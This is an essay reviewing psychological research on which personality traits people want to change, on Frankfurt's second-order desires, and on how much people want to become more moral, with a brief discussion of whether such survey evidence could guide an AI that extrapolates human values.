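# What people want to change about their own personalities and motives, and whether it can guide AI that extrapolates human values

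## The question and the ideas it rests on

A change goal is a person's stated wish to have more or less of some personality trait, for example to be calmer or more outgoing. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports that, averaged across many countries, about 60% of young adults currently want to change their personality. Philosophers discuss a related idea, the second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Psychologists study change goals with questionnaires and trials, while philosophers have mostly worked with invented cases. A few AI researchers have suggested that an advanced AI should take such wishes into account when it works out what people want. Whether the psychologists' evidence can support that use depends a good deal on what people want when they say they want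 to be different.

Ruth, an invented but ordinary person, is thirty-four and keeps the books for a small firm. She lies awake before meetings and would like to be less anxious. She pays for a gym but never goes. She minds the money less than the fact that she never feels like going, and she wishes she did. She has never thought of becoming more honest, although she will tell a client that an invoice went out yesterday when it is still on her desk.

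Ruth's anxiety is a trait, a fairly stable tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Staying at home on a particular Tuesday is a behaviour. Her motive is what moves her to do it, in this case the wish to lie down. Her belief that health matters a great deal is a value, even if she doesn't always act on it. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that serve as guiding principles across situations.

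Traits and values are the pair people most often confuse, because the same word can name either. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness as their example. Someone with the trait tends to behave kindly, while someone with the value thinks being kind is important. The two go together to some extent, and some researchers regard values as little more than expressions of traits. But when Lake and colleagues followed more than two thousand Australian adults for two years, they found that the values people ranked highly were more stable than the ones they ranked low, whereas a trait was about equally stable whether a person had a lot of it or a little. This is a reason not to infer someone's values from their trait scores. One can't infer them from the person's change goals either. Ruth may place honesty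 near the top of her values but have no goal to be more honest, because she thinks she is honest enough already or because the question has never come up.

### The Big Five and their facets

Most research on change goals uses the Big Five, the standard grouping of personality traits. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) divides each of the five into three narrower traits, called facets.

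| Trait | Facets | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level | Starting a conversation with the stranger in the next seat |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respectfulness, trust | Assuming that a friend who is late had a good reason |
| Conscientiousness | Organization, productiveness, responsibility | Filing a tax return weeks before the deadline |
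| Emotional stability | Low anxiety, low depression, low emotional volatility | Sleeping normally the night before a job interview |
| Openness | Intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination | Going to see work by a painter one has never heard of |

A broad trait sums up a lot of behaviour in one number, while a facet describes a narrower part of it more exactly, which matters when people say what they want to change. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a study in which people could pick only three facets to change. Among the facets of extraversion, they preferred sociability to assertiveness and energy level. They also preferred lowering anxiety and depression to lowering volatility. So a person who wants "more extraversion" may want more of only one of its three facets.

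The trait labels can also mislead. For their questionnaire, Soto and John renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality", because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis. They renamed openness to experience "open-mindedness", because people outside psychology often take openness to mean being open with other people, which is closer to extraversion. A survey that asks people whether they want to be "more open" is therefore likely to get some answers about the wrong trait. Honesty is also not among the fifteen facets, so a survey built on them could not show directly whether Ruth wants to be more honest.

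### Desires about desires

Ruth's wish about the gym is a different kind of wish from her wish about anxiety. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the standard account of wishes like the one about the gym. It defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something, such as smoking or going for a run. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. People have many first-order desires at once and don't act on most of them, so Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the desire that moves a person to act, which for Ruth on Tuesday is her desire to lie down.

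A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to crave the drug but not to take it, and he might sensibly make sure beforehand that he can't. He has only a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a desire. A man who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him also has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, because he wants a certain desire to be his will.

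Frankfurt adds that the man at the desk must already have some desire to concentrate, or he could not coherently want it to prevail. Ruth's wish therefore fits the definition of a second-order volition if she has a faint inclination to exercise that she never acts on, but it does not quite fit if she has no inclination at all and wants to acquire one that would move her to act. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows that there may be non-standard cases, and describes someone who admires another person so much that he wants to have the same will, without knowing what the other person wants. A fair number of ordinary wishes to be "more like her" are probably of this kind.

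The best-known part of the paper is about three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and will take the drug whatever they think about it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he never does. Frankfurt argues that because the addict has sided with that desire, he can meaningfully say that the force behind his action is not his own, even though the craving is literally his.

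The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which one moves him to act. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's term for any creature without second-order volitions. He includes all non-human animals and very young children, and he thinks adults can also act wantonly, some more often than others. A wanton can be intelligent and deliberate, so the addict may plan carefully how to get the drug. By this standard, Ruth acts wantonly when she tells her small lies about invoices, because she has never asked herself whether she wants the desire behind them to move her to act.

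The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving began to fade he would try to bring it back. Frankfurt holds that the addict's will is not free, since the craving would move him to take the drug whether he liked it or not. Yet he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the craving to move him.

Frankfurt holds that people can be as ambivalent and self-deceived about these higher-order wishes as about anything else they want. This makes it harder for researchers to learn about the wishes by asking. He also says the wishes don't have to be moral or even well considered. A person may form a second-order volition capriciously, and it is an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference. Philosophers have since argued about whether such a wish represents the person any better than their other desires do.

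### Why a change goal is not a second-order desire

In the 1971 paper, Frankfurt writes of people wanting to be different "in their preferences and purposes". His later Tanner lectures (Frankfurt 2005) are broader. They describe people who step back from their own feelings, approve or disapprove of them, and want either to remain the sort of person they see or to be different. Ruth's wish to be less anxious is a reflective wish about herself, but it belongs under this broader description because anxiety is a feeling and a habit of mind, and she could lose it without wanting anything new.

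Sociability is less clear. A man who says he would like to be more sociable may mean that he wants to know how to keep a conversation going. In that case he already wants company but lacks a skill, and his desires don't need to change. Psychologists treat skills and traits as separate things. *What I do and what I can do* (Soto, Napolitano and colleagues, 2023), for example, compared the two as predictors of academic success. Or the man may want to feel at ease in a crowded room where he now feels dread, which is a wish for a feeling. He has a second-order desire only in a third case, where he is competent and calm at parties but would always rather be at home, and wishes he looked forward to them.

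The official definition doesn't settle which he means. Soto and John describe sociability as a "desire to socially approach and engage with others", so by this definition a wish for more of it is a wish for a stronger desire. But people who fill in a personality questionnaire see only short phrases like "is outgoing, sociable", and a man could want that phrase to be true of him for any of these reasons, or because he would like a girlfriend. In the digital-coaching study, the people who chose to become more extraverted were mostly single men who scored particularly low on sociability. Some of them were plausibly more interested in meeting someone than in changing how they felt about company, but their choice of goal doesn't show whether they were.

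A rough test for telling a change goal from a second-order desire is to imagine granting the wish in only one of its senses. If the man would have what he asked for once he was fluent at small talk, even with his desires unchanged, he had a change goal and no second-order desire. A person can also have a second-order desire without a change goal. Frankfurt's physician wants to have a craving but does not want to become a different sort of person, and someone who wants to stop loving a particular ex-husband need not want to change any of her traits.

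This distinction matters to some AI researchers because *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they were improved in certain ways. One of those improvements is that we "were more the people we wished we were", as quoted in the entry of the same name on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate has taken place. Surveys of change goals look like evidence of who people wish they were, but an AI could misread them. If the man who wants to be more sociable only wants to be better at small talk, an AI that modelled his improved self as wanting more company would be acting on the wishes of someone he never asked to become.

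### How researchers measure traits and effects

Nearly everything psychologists know about change goals comes from self-report, in which people describe themselves. In Soto and John's questionnaire, people rate 60 short statements from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Typical statements, from the copy UC San Diego hosts, are "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" and "Prefers to have others take charge". Half the statements for each facet describe its low end, so a person who agrees with everything gets a middle score. This corrects for a tendency to agree with every statement, but not for people's mistaken beliefs about themselves.

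An informant report is a rating by somebody who knows the person well, usually of the person's traits and occasionally of how they ought to change. The protocol for a smartphone coaching trial, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, combines self-reports with informant reports. Participants rate their own traits, see their results and choose one of nine goals. They also send a link to at least three friends and relatives and to their partner, who rate them on a shorter form. A friend can often see whether Ruth has become calmer, but will mostly have to learn from Ruth whether she wants to want to exercise. Participants can choose to increase or decrease any of four traits, but for ethical reasons they can only choose to decrease negative emotionality, which includes the tendency to worry.

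A correlation, written *r*, measures how well one measurement predicts another, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 or −1 means perfectly. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) gives the correlation between height and weight among American adults as .44, and describes a way to turn a correlation into a count of people. If 100 people in a group of 200 want to become more outgoing, and 100 of the 200 do become more outgoing over the next year, a correlation of 0 between the wish and the change means that 50 of the 100 who had the wish changed. For any other correlation, the number is 50 plus 50 times the correlation. A correlation of .20 therefore means that 60 of the 100 who had the wish changed, compared with 40 of the 100 who did not have it.

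A standardised effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far people's scores typically are from the average. Suppose a group that has had coaching averages 2.8 on a five-point anxiety scale, a group still waiting for it averages 3.1, and the standard deviation is 0.6. The difference of 0.3 is half the standard deviation, so *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 69% of the waiting group are more anxious than the average person who had the coaching. With groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.5 is the same as a correlation of about .24.

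An effect size of .24 falls between medium and large on the scale Funder and Ozer propose, which calls .10 small, .20 medium and .30 large. They cite a review of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology in which the average was .19. The effect of ibuprofen and similar drugs on pain is .14. They think an effect of .40 or more is likely to be a gross overestimate that will rarely appear in a large sample or in a replication.

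## Goals to change personality traits

Estimates of the share of people who want to change their personality range from 29% to 97%, depending largely on how researchers ask the question. Much of that spread appears even when the same people answer every version in one sitting.

### Rating scales and plain questions

The highest figures come from the Change Big Five Inventory, which Hudson and Roberts (2014) introduced in *Goals to change personality traits*. They reworded the 44 statements of an older Big Five questionnaire as wishes, such as "I want to be talkative". People rate each wish on a five-point scale from −2 (they want to be much less like this than they are now) to +2 (much more like this), with 0 meaning they want no change.

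W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, part of a psychology textbook, reprints the eight statements for extraversion. Three describe the quiet end of the trait, so the researcher reverses those answers before taking the average. Suppose Ruth wants to be more talkative, energetic, assertive and outgoing (+1 each) and less quiet and less shy (−1 each, reversed to +1). She doesn't want to change how reserved or how enthusiastic she is. Her answers add up to 6, which gives an average of 0.75 over the eight statements. The usual average is about 0.80, and anything above 1.5 is very high. Most people who want to be more extraverted want only a moderate change.

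Between 87% and 97% of Hudson and Roberts's participants wanted an increase in each trait. Later accounts give the same range but differ on the lowest trait, which is extraversion in Good Medicine (2015) and agreeableness in W. W. Norton. Hudson and colleagues (2018) put the usual result for rating scales at 85% to 95%. For the master's thesis *Who Do You Want to Be?*, Rodriguez (2022) gave the inventory to 243 people at a New York college and found that 84% wanted to be more agreeable and 98% more emotionally stable.

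These percentages may overstate how many people want to change a trait, because Rodriguez treats any positive average as a desire to increase it. Someone who wants to be more "full of energy" and leaves the other seven statements at zero is counted as having a goal to become more extraverted, when she may only want to be less tired.

Nearly all the early participants were students, who might be unusually keen to change themselves. Hudson and Fraley (2016), in *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?*, therefore surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70. For each of the Big Five traits, at least 78% of people at every age wanted an increase. Older adults were slightly less likely to want one, and wanted slightly smaller increases. W. W. Norton cites an internet survey of 594 people aged 18 to 74 that found a correlation of .024 between age and the desire to change,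 which is practically zero.

Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues (2021), in *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?*, asked 13,278 college students in 55 countries and Hong Kong a plainer question: "Is there an aspect of your personality that you're currently trying to change?" Those who said yes then typed in what it was. With men and women weighted equally, 60.40% said yes. It makes sense that this figure is lower than the inventory's, because people can want to be calmer for years without trying to be.

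The share of people trying to change their personalities ranges from 21.41% in Kenya to 81.91% in Thailand. The United States, where psychologists had done almost all the earlier research, was one of seven samples below half, at about 48%. The Kenyan sample had just 139 students, but chance alone could not produce a sixty-point gap. Baranski and colleagues checked 35 national characteristics, including income per head and individualism, and none correlated with the share trying to change at the threshold they had set. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since local researchers had to put "trying to change" an "aspect of your personality" into 42 languages.

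The best evidence that question wording matters comes from *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated with Lack of Desire* (Ackerman, 2025), a master's thesis at Michigan State University. In the study, 1,102 students reported whether they wanted to change and whether they had a goal to change, first for "my personality" and then for each of the Big Five traits.

| | "My personality" | At least one of the Big Five |
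|---|---|---|
| Wants to change | 37.30% | 89.56% |
| Has a goal to change | 28.77% | 76.32% |

Some of the jump between the columns is arithmetic, because five questions give a person five chances to say yes. If half the students had said yes to each one independently, 97% would have said yes at least once. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 39.20% of students wanted to change even agreeableness, the least popular choice. Ackerman suggests that people may not think of anything to change until they see it in front of them, or that they may feel awkward repeatedly saying no to a researcher who is plainly interested in change. The thesis's results can't distinguish between these explanations. "Change my personality" may also sound more like becoming somebody else than being a bit tidier does.

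The rows of the table also differ because some students' goals did not match their desires. About 19% of the students who wanted to change their personality said they had no goal to do so, which is unsurprising, since goals take work. More surprisingly, 5% of those who did not want to change their personality in general had a goal to change it, and 14% of those who did not want to change their emotional stability had a goal to change that. Ackerman suggests that these students feel they need to change but would rather not have to. If so, people's goals are an imperfect guide to who they wish they were.

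### What people name in their own words

Three research assistants sorted all the answers students had typed for Baranski and colleagues by trait and facet. They counted only each student's first goal and accepted a code if two of the three agreed on it. Of the students who were trying to change, 29.73% wanted more emotional stability, 19.71% more conscientiousness, 15.94% more extraversion and 13.53% more agreeableness. Most of the remaining answers were too vague to sort, made no sense, or concerned the person's body or an addiction.

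These are shares of the people trying to change, so the students working on their emotional stability were only about 18% of the whole sample. The results differ most from the inventory's for openness. When Rodriguez's participants rated statements, 90% wanted to be more open, but only 1.32% of the students who had to come up with a goal themselves named openness. Counting one goal per person doesn't explain much of this difference, because few students gave more than one. People seem happy to become more imaginative or curious when someone suggests it, but they rarely think of it as a goal themselves.

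The ranking is similar when people must choose one goal from a list. In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, the 552 people who completed the program had each chosen one of nine goals before it began. Of these, 30.4% chose less negative emotionality, 25.4% more conscientiousness and 19.9% more extraversion, the same order as in the free answers. Another 8.0% chose more openness, several times its share of the free answers, perhaps because it was on the list. These people had signed up for a coaching app and finished the program, so the close agreement on the top three goals may be partly luck.

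The free answers are most useful for showing which facets of a trait students wanted to change. Of the students who wanted more extraversion, 78.53% wanted to be more sociable, 12.36% more assertive and 2.93% more energetic. Of those who wanted more conscientiousness, 54.38% wanted to be more productive, 27.14% more responsible and only 11.86% better organized. So people who want more extraversion usually want to be less shy, and those who want more conscientiousness very often want to stop procrastinating. Goals for emotional stability were more evenly spread, with 37.03% wanting to be less depressed, 30.12% less volatile and 25.65% less anxious.

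Some goals were hard to classify, especially those about confidence. The coders put "becoming more confident and self-assured" under lower depression, and "more confidence when expressing myself and making decisions" under assertiveness. Another team might have classified these goals differently and found more people who wanted to be assertive.

The inventory results suggest otherwise. According to Rodriguez, Hudson and Roberts found that people who wanted to be more talkative also tended to want to be more assertive, as if they wanted the whole trait. Both results can be right, because people who want to improve will agree with many attractive statements, and their answers will correlate whether or not they care about each one. Their open-ended answers are probably a better guide to what bothers them, while their ratings show what else they would accept.

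### The compensatory pattern

People low in a trait generally want to increase it more than people high in it do. This compensatory pattern is strong for extraversion, emotional stability and conscientiousness, weak for agreeableness and nearly absent for openness. Thielmann and de Vries (2021), in *Who wants to change and how?*, reviewed the earlier evidence and stressed that people do not want to improve equally on all desirable traits.

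The international data show much the same ordering. Among students who were trying to change, extraversion correlated −.23 with naming it as the goal, conscientiousness −.16 and agreeableness −.08. Negative emotionality correlated .19 with the goal of reducing it. These correlations are modest for a relationship called "strong", partly because a yes-or-no answer that only one person in six gives can't correlate very highly with a trait score. If the least extraverted sixth of the students had named extraversion and nobody else had, the correlation would have been only about −.66.

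The weak result for agreeableness is partly specific to the United States. Baranski and colleagues found no link there, as in earlier American studies, but a strong one in more than a dozen other countries. In Slovakia and Germany, people's goals had little relation to their current traits, or even a slight one in the opposite direction.

Counting only one goal per person also distorts these correlations. Extraverted students were slightly more likely than introverted ones to name agreeableness as a goal (*r* = .10 in the published table, though the discussion section gives the opposite direction). This could happen even if outgoing people are no more concerned with being kind, because an introvert who typed "shyness" would not have had a second goal counted.

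We can only guess why a lack of openness bothers people so little. It may be because someone with no interest in painting doesn't usually miss it, while a shy person who wants friends regularly runs into the problem.

The pattern has a statistical weakness, because the same person usually rates both their current trait and how much they want to change it. Suppose Ruth rates her calmness from 1 to 5 and wants to be at 4. On Monday, after a bad night, she rates herself 2 and says she wants to be two points calmer. On Friday she would have rated herself 3 and asked for one point. Now suppose 200 people are exactly as calm as Ruth and also want to be at 4, but half of them answer on a bad day. That half will rate themselves lower and want more change, so self-ratings and desired change will have a correlation of −1 even though all 200 people are equally calm.

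Real data are less extreme, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose day-to-day noise of this kind accounts for a fifth of the variation in people's self-ratings, and the same noise, reversed, accounts for a fifth of the variation in how much change they ask for. Even if people's true levels are unrelated to what they want, the correlation will be −.20, which is close to the figure for extraversion. Noise that affects only one of the two measures makes a real link look weaker. If the true correlation is −.30 and a fifth of the variation in each measure is separate noise, researchers will see about −.24.

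Ratings by other people are a useful check on self-reports, because a friend's rating doesn't depend on how the person being rated slept. *Who Wants to Become More Conscientious, More Extraverted, or Less Neurotic* describes 1,196 people who chose a trait to work on with a digital coach. Those who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves low in it, and observers did too, so the pattern is not just an artefact of self-report. But they also disagreed with their observers more than others did, which suggests that some of them judged themselves too harshly.

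Ackerman found something similar in the 383 students whose friends or relatives also filled in a survey. Students whom others rated low in extraversion, emotional stability or conscientiousness had a stronger desire to change, averaged over all five traits. Others' ratings of agreeableness and openness didn't predict this desire. The three traits that did predict it are the same three for which the compensatory pattern is strong.

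### Why people want to change

Many of these wishes seem to start from dissatisfaction with life. Hudson and Roberts found that people who wanted to change their traits tended to be less satisfied with their lives. According to W. W. Norton, the students who most wanted to be extraverted were unhappy with their friendships, emotions, leisure or sex lives, while those who most wanted to be conscientious were unhappy with work or school. People seem to work out which trait would fix the problem and then wish for it.

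Later results are more mixed. In Rodriguez's sample, the less satisfied people were with life, the more they wanted emotional stability (*r* = −.29) and, to a lesser degree, conscientiousness (−.15). But life satisfaction was not reliably linked to wanting more extraversion (−.08), although that link was one of the clearer results in the original study. Among students across the world, happier ones were somewhat less likely to be trying to change (−.17), and the best predictor of trying was negative emotionality (.24). People high in negative emotionality may well be unhappy with their jobs, their friends and themselves all at once, in which case the dissatisfaction need not cause the wish to change.

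Ackerman asked the 411 students who wanted to change their personality to select their reasons from a list. Most selected greater confidence (80%), self-esteem (75%), happiness (72%) and life satisfaction (64%), but only 20% selected dissatisfaction with their current traits. That is strange, given how well people's current traits predict their goals. Ackerman's explanation, which seems right, is that students don't think about themselves in terms of the Big Five when they consider changing.

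The list may have influenced the answers, though, because people readily agree to things they would not have brought up, as with openness. In a pilot study where students wrote their reasons in their own words, self-esteem, happiness and life satisfaction were among the least common.

Of the students who did not want to change, about 82% said this was because their personality made them unique, as many said it was because they were content with themselves despite their flaws, and 72% thought changing would make them less authentic. Only 12% thought it would be too hard, and 13% thought it was impossible. So most of them preferred to stay as they were, rather than having given up on a wish to be different.

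If people mostly want traits for the sake of confidence and happiness, their wishes depend on a prediction that the traits will bring them. Ruth may want to be more outgoing because she expects to enjoy life more, and she might drop the wish if she learned that she wouldn't. Another person might want to be more patient with his children whether or not it made him happier. The two could give identical answers on the inventory.

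### Whether the answers only repeat social norms

Almost everyone who wants to change wants to change in ways other people approve of. Less than 2% of the open-ended answers described attempts to decrease a desirable trait. This suggests that people may be repeating what a well-adjusted person is supposed to want.

The compensatory pattern can't show whether people want to change for the sake of the trait itself or because of a social norm. A man who has absorbed the norm that people should be outgoing, and judges himself by it, will ask for more change the further he falls short. His answers would look just like those of a man who wanted company for its own sake.

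Some evidence suggests that local ideals shape which changes people want. Among people who wanted to change, the United States was in the top five countries for the share who wanted more extraversion and in the bottom ten for the share who wanted more emotional stability. Rodriguez also asked participants to rate their internal reasons for each goal (enjoying the effort and thinking the goal important) and their external reasons (winning rewards or admiration and avoiding shame). On a five-point scale, external reasons scored higher than internal ones for extraversion (4.00 against 3.72), while internal reasons scored higher for emotional stability (4.34 against 3.84), openness (4.13 against 3.67) and agreeableness (4.29 against 4.00). The two tied for conscientiousness, but that result means little because the two internal items for it were barely consistent with each other. The extraversion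 score is also based only on the wish to be talkative, which may attract more social pressure than the rest of the trait. Every average was well above the midpoint, so people mostly had both kinds of reason.

Other findings count against the idea that people are only reciting norms. Honesty and fairness are about as widely approved as any traits, but *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (Sun and Goodwin, 2020) found that people are less interested in changing these than in changing their anxiety or sociability. In Ackerman's survey, 24% of those who wanted to change hoped to win others' approval, while 72% hoped to depend less on what others thought. However, people may not admit to social pressure or even notice it, so these self-reports are limited evidence.

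About 80% of the friends and relatives whom Ackerman's students nominated disagreed that the student should change his or her personality, and the nominees' opinions correlated only .14 to .17 with the students' own desires and goals. Students presumably nominated people who like them, which would make the answers kinder. But if students wanted to change mainly because the people around them demanded it, those correlations should be higher. Across the 12 studies that Hudson, Fraley and colleagues (2020) pooled in *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth*, people with stronger change goals later changed more in the direction they wanted.

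Social norms probably do a lot to determine whether people want more or less of a trait, while their own problems have more influence on which trait they choose to change. The case for social influence is strongest for extraversion, where people's reasons have the most to do with reward, admiration and shame. A shy man may sincerely want to be more outgoing, but he might not have wanted this in a country that admired reserve.

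## How much people want to become more moral

Most people would like to be somewhat more honest, kind and fair, but they want this less than they want to be calmer, livelier or more productive, so their top goals alone may not show it. Some people have no wish to be more moral, and a few would like to be more manipulative.

Researchers consider a trait more morally relevant the more raters think it matters to being a good person. Raters put honesty, compassion and fairness near the top, and anxiety, sociability and productiveness near the bottom. Traits within the same Big Five domain can differ in moral relevance. Compassion and trust are both facets of agreeableness, for example, but trust arguably has less to do with being good. Honesty is not one of the fifteen facets, so researchers have to add their own questions about it.

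### What people want for themselves and for their friends

For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin surveyed 800 people, in two groups, about their Big Five traits and then about honesty, fairness, loyalty, purity and morality in general. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, gives an example of how they measured the desire to change. Participants responded to wishes such as "I want to be helpful and unselfish with others", which are worded like those in the Change Big Five Inventory. Participants also nominated people who knew them well, and 958 of these informants rated the participants' traits and how much they wanted the participants to change.

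The more morally relevant a trait was, the less people wanted to change it. Sun and Goodwin found this even when they controlled for current trait levels, so it doesn't seem to be only because people rate themselves higher on honesty than on calmness and have less room to improve. Roughly speaking, a man who rates himself 3 out of 5 on both fairness and calmness will tend to want to increase his calmness more than his fairness.

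People who saw themselves as low in a trait tended to want more of it, but this tendency was also weaker for moral traits than for the others. In an interview for Washington University in St. Louis' *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, Sun says that very introverted people usually want to become more comfortable in company, while people who admit they aren't especially honest, humble or compassionate tend not to feel much need to improve.

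The gap looks much larger when people have to prioritize. Reynolds reports that in one of the two groups, 48% listed becoming less anxious among the three changes they most wanted, and 44% listed becoming less depressed. Only 9% listed becoming more compassionate, and 3% listed becoming more moral in general.

The informants also cared less about moral traits, and the changes they wanted were similar to those participants wanted for themselves, but smaller. They might have been expected to care more about moral traits, because a friend's dishonesty affects other people, while a friend's anxiety is mainly the friend's problem. Reynolds takes the result as an encouraging sign that friends think about what would make the person's life better. That may be so, but the participants chose their own informants, and people don't usually stay close to someone they consider a liar. Friends may also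 not be the people affected by someone's moral failings, as with Ruth, whose friends have never had to wait for one of her invoices.

Friends may not be good judges of honesty. Gander and Wagner's *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (2023) compared people's ratings of themselves on 24 traits with ratings from 1,739 partners, friends and relatives. Agreement was lowest for honesty, with a correlation of .17, and highest for spirituality, at .61. By Funder and Ozer's method, if 100 of 200 people think they are more honest than the other 100, the people who know them will agree about only 59 of the first 100, compared with 50 if they guessed.

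### A low priority is not the absence of a wish

The 24 traits that Gander and Wagner studied are "character strengths", a standard list of traits that people value across cultures, from kindness and fairness to humor and creativity. The first sample was 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online program to increase their well-being. The second was 6,787 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, taking a free online test of character strengths. Everyone rated how much they wanted to change each strength on the −2 to +2 scale used in the Change Big Five Inventory.

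On average, people in both samples wanted to increase all 24 strengths, and few wanted to reduce any. Their wish to increase honesty, kindness, fairness, teamwork, forgiveness and humility was weaker than average. Both samples probably had a larger share of people interested in self-improvement than the general population does, so how strongly people wanted to change may not generalise. The order of the strengths, ranked by how much people wanted to increase them, was similar in both samples.

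In the first sample, 1,018 people then picked one strength to work on for eight weeks. They had to choose from the five they had most wanted to increase. If they had chosen at random, each strength would have received about 4.2% of the choices.

| Strength | Wish to increase it, compared with the average strength | Share who chose to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Stronger | 16% |
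| Zest | Stronger | 14% |
| Hope | Stronger | 12% |
| Love | Stronger | 10% |
| Gratitude | Stronger | 2% |
| Appreciation of beauty | About average | 1% |
| Honesty | Weaker | 3% |
| Kindness | Weaker | 1% |
| Fairness | Weaker | Under 1% |

People can want to be kinder or fairer without choosing either as a priority, so the last rows don't show that hardly anyone wants this. Suppose 100 people all want to be one point kinder and two points higher in zest, hope, love, bravery and self-regulation. If each person lists the five strengths they most want to increase, nobody will list kindness, even though everyone wants to be kinder. The same problem applies to the top-three lists in Sun and Goodwin's study. Gratitude shows how much rankings can differ from ratings, since people wanted more of it than of most strengths but rarely chose to work on it.

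Some people are also already working on traits of this kind. Only about 8% of all the students Baranski and colleagues surveyed were trying to become more agreeable, but they thought of that goal without being shown a list.

Spirituality was the only one of the 24 strengths that didn't follow the compensatory pattern. The more spiritual people already were, the more spiritual they wanted to become, while people with little spirituality seldom wanted more. Honesty followed the pattern when people rated themselves, but people whose partners or friends thought they lacked honesty were hardly any keener than others to become more honest.

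Gander and Wagner also examined what the most wanted strengths have in common. They scored a strength's moral value by how far people who had a lot of it also rated themselves as ethical, and its link with well-being by how far those people also reported being happy and fulfilled. Taken alone, a higher moral value went with a weaker wish for change (standardised coefficients, which can be read much like correlations, were −.14 and −.09 in the two samples), while a closer link with well-being went with a stronger wish (.23 and .11). When they analysed these together with two other attributes, the link with well-being still predicted people's wishes in both samples and moral value did not.

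So people may want honesty less than zest because honest people aren't much happier than others, whereas zestful people are. But it's hard to separate the effect of a strength's moral value from that of its link with well-being, because the study compared only 24 strengths and the more moral ones tended to have weaker links with well-being (a correlation of about −.3). The moral scores are also rather indirect, since they rely on people's opinions of their own virtue. The result is good evidence that well-being matters to what people wish for, but weaker evidence that morality makes no difference of its own.

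### The moral improvements people name

In *How and why people want to be more moral* (2023), Sun and colleagues asked people to describe one thing they would want to change about themselves to become more morally good. Kara-Yakoubian reports in *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) that 954 of the participants were visitors to YourMorals.org, a website for research on moral psychology, and 864 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay.

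The most common answer was to become more compassionate, followed by becoming less reactive and more honest. One person wanted to "practice more kindness toward others in daily life". People more often wanted to do more of something good than to stop doing something bad. The wording of the question may have encouraged this in the first sample, because it only mentioned becoming more good. In the second sample, the question also mentioned becoming "less morally bad", and half the people read that part first.

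The second most common answer, being less reactive, shows a problem with dividing traits into moral and nonmoral ones. It is very close to being less volatile, which is a facet of emotional stability and counts as one of the less moral traits in Sun and Goodwin's study. A father who wants to stop shouting at his children would presumably report wanting to be less volatile in that study. His answer would count towards the conclusion that people care more about being calm than about being good, even though he wants to be calm for his children's sake. The study may therefore underestimate how often people have moral reasons for wanting to change.

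But many people who wanted to be more moral had reasons that were not especially moral. Nearly half of those in the first sample said they were most motivated to improve for their own sake, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Another 16% mainly had their immediate family in mind, and fewer still were thinking of friends, acquaintances or people in general. According to Gander and Wagner's summary of the study, the best predictor of how motivated people were was how much they expected the change to benefit their own well-being. They generally expected honesty to bring fewer benefits than other moral changes, for themselves and others. Sun suggests they may have been thinking of the white lies that spare people's feelings. Ruth's story about the invoice spares her client some irritation and herself an awkward phone call, so she might well see no gain in giving it up.

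Kara-Yakoubian also reports that people were less motivated to make changes related to agreeableness. This is surprising given the popularity of compassion, which is part of agreeableness. Perhaps compassion is what comes to mind when a researcher asks what would make someone a better person, but not what people most want to work on. We can't tell from the study how many participants already wanted to be more moral, because they were asked in a way that assumed they would change something. They were also asked about improvements they would like to make, which may differ from the ones they are already attempting.

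### Honesty-humility and the dark traits

Some researchers prefer the HEXACO model of personality, which has six traits instead of five. The additional trait is honesty-humility, and people who score high on it are sincere, fair and modest, and don't feel entitled to special treatment. In three studies using this model, Thielmann and de Vries found that people low in honesty-humility were no keener to increase it than people high in it. The same was true of openness to experience. For the other four traits, people with lower scores were keener to increase them.

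But the differences between the traits disappeared when people received feedback on their personality before stating their goals. Thielmann and de Vries suggest that people may generally want to improve once they know themselves well enough. Someone who has never had reason to think she is less honest than other people might first want to change when a test tells her that she is. That would matter for working out what people would want if they knew more, since the wish appears only after the person learns something. Feedback may also create some of the wish by embarrassing people, because it's awkward to hear from a psychologist that you score low on honesty and then reply that you're happy to stay that way.

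Embarrassment doesn't fit easily with another of their results. For most traits, people wanted to change when they thought others would disapprove of their current level, but this did not explain their goals for honesty-humility or openness. Thielmann and de Vries connect these two traits with differences in people's values. A man who cares a lot about money and status may know others think he should be more modest, and see no reason to agree with them.

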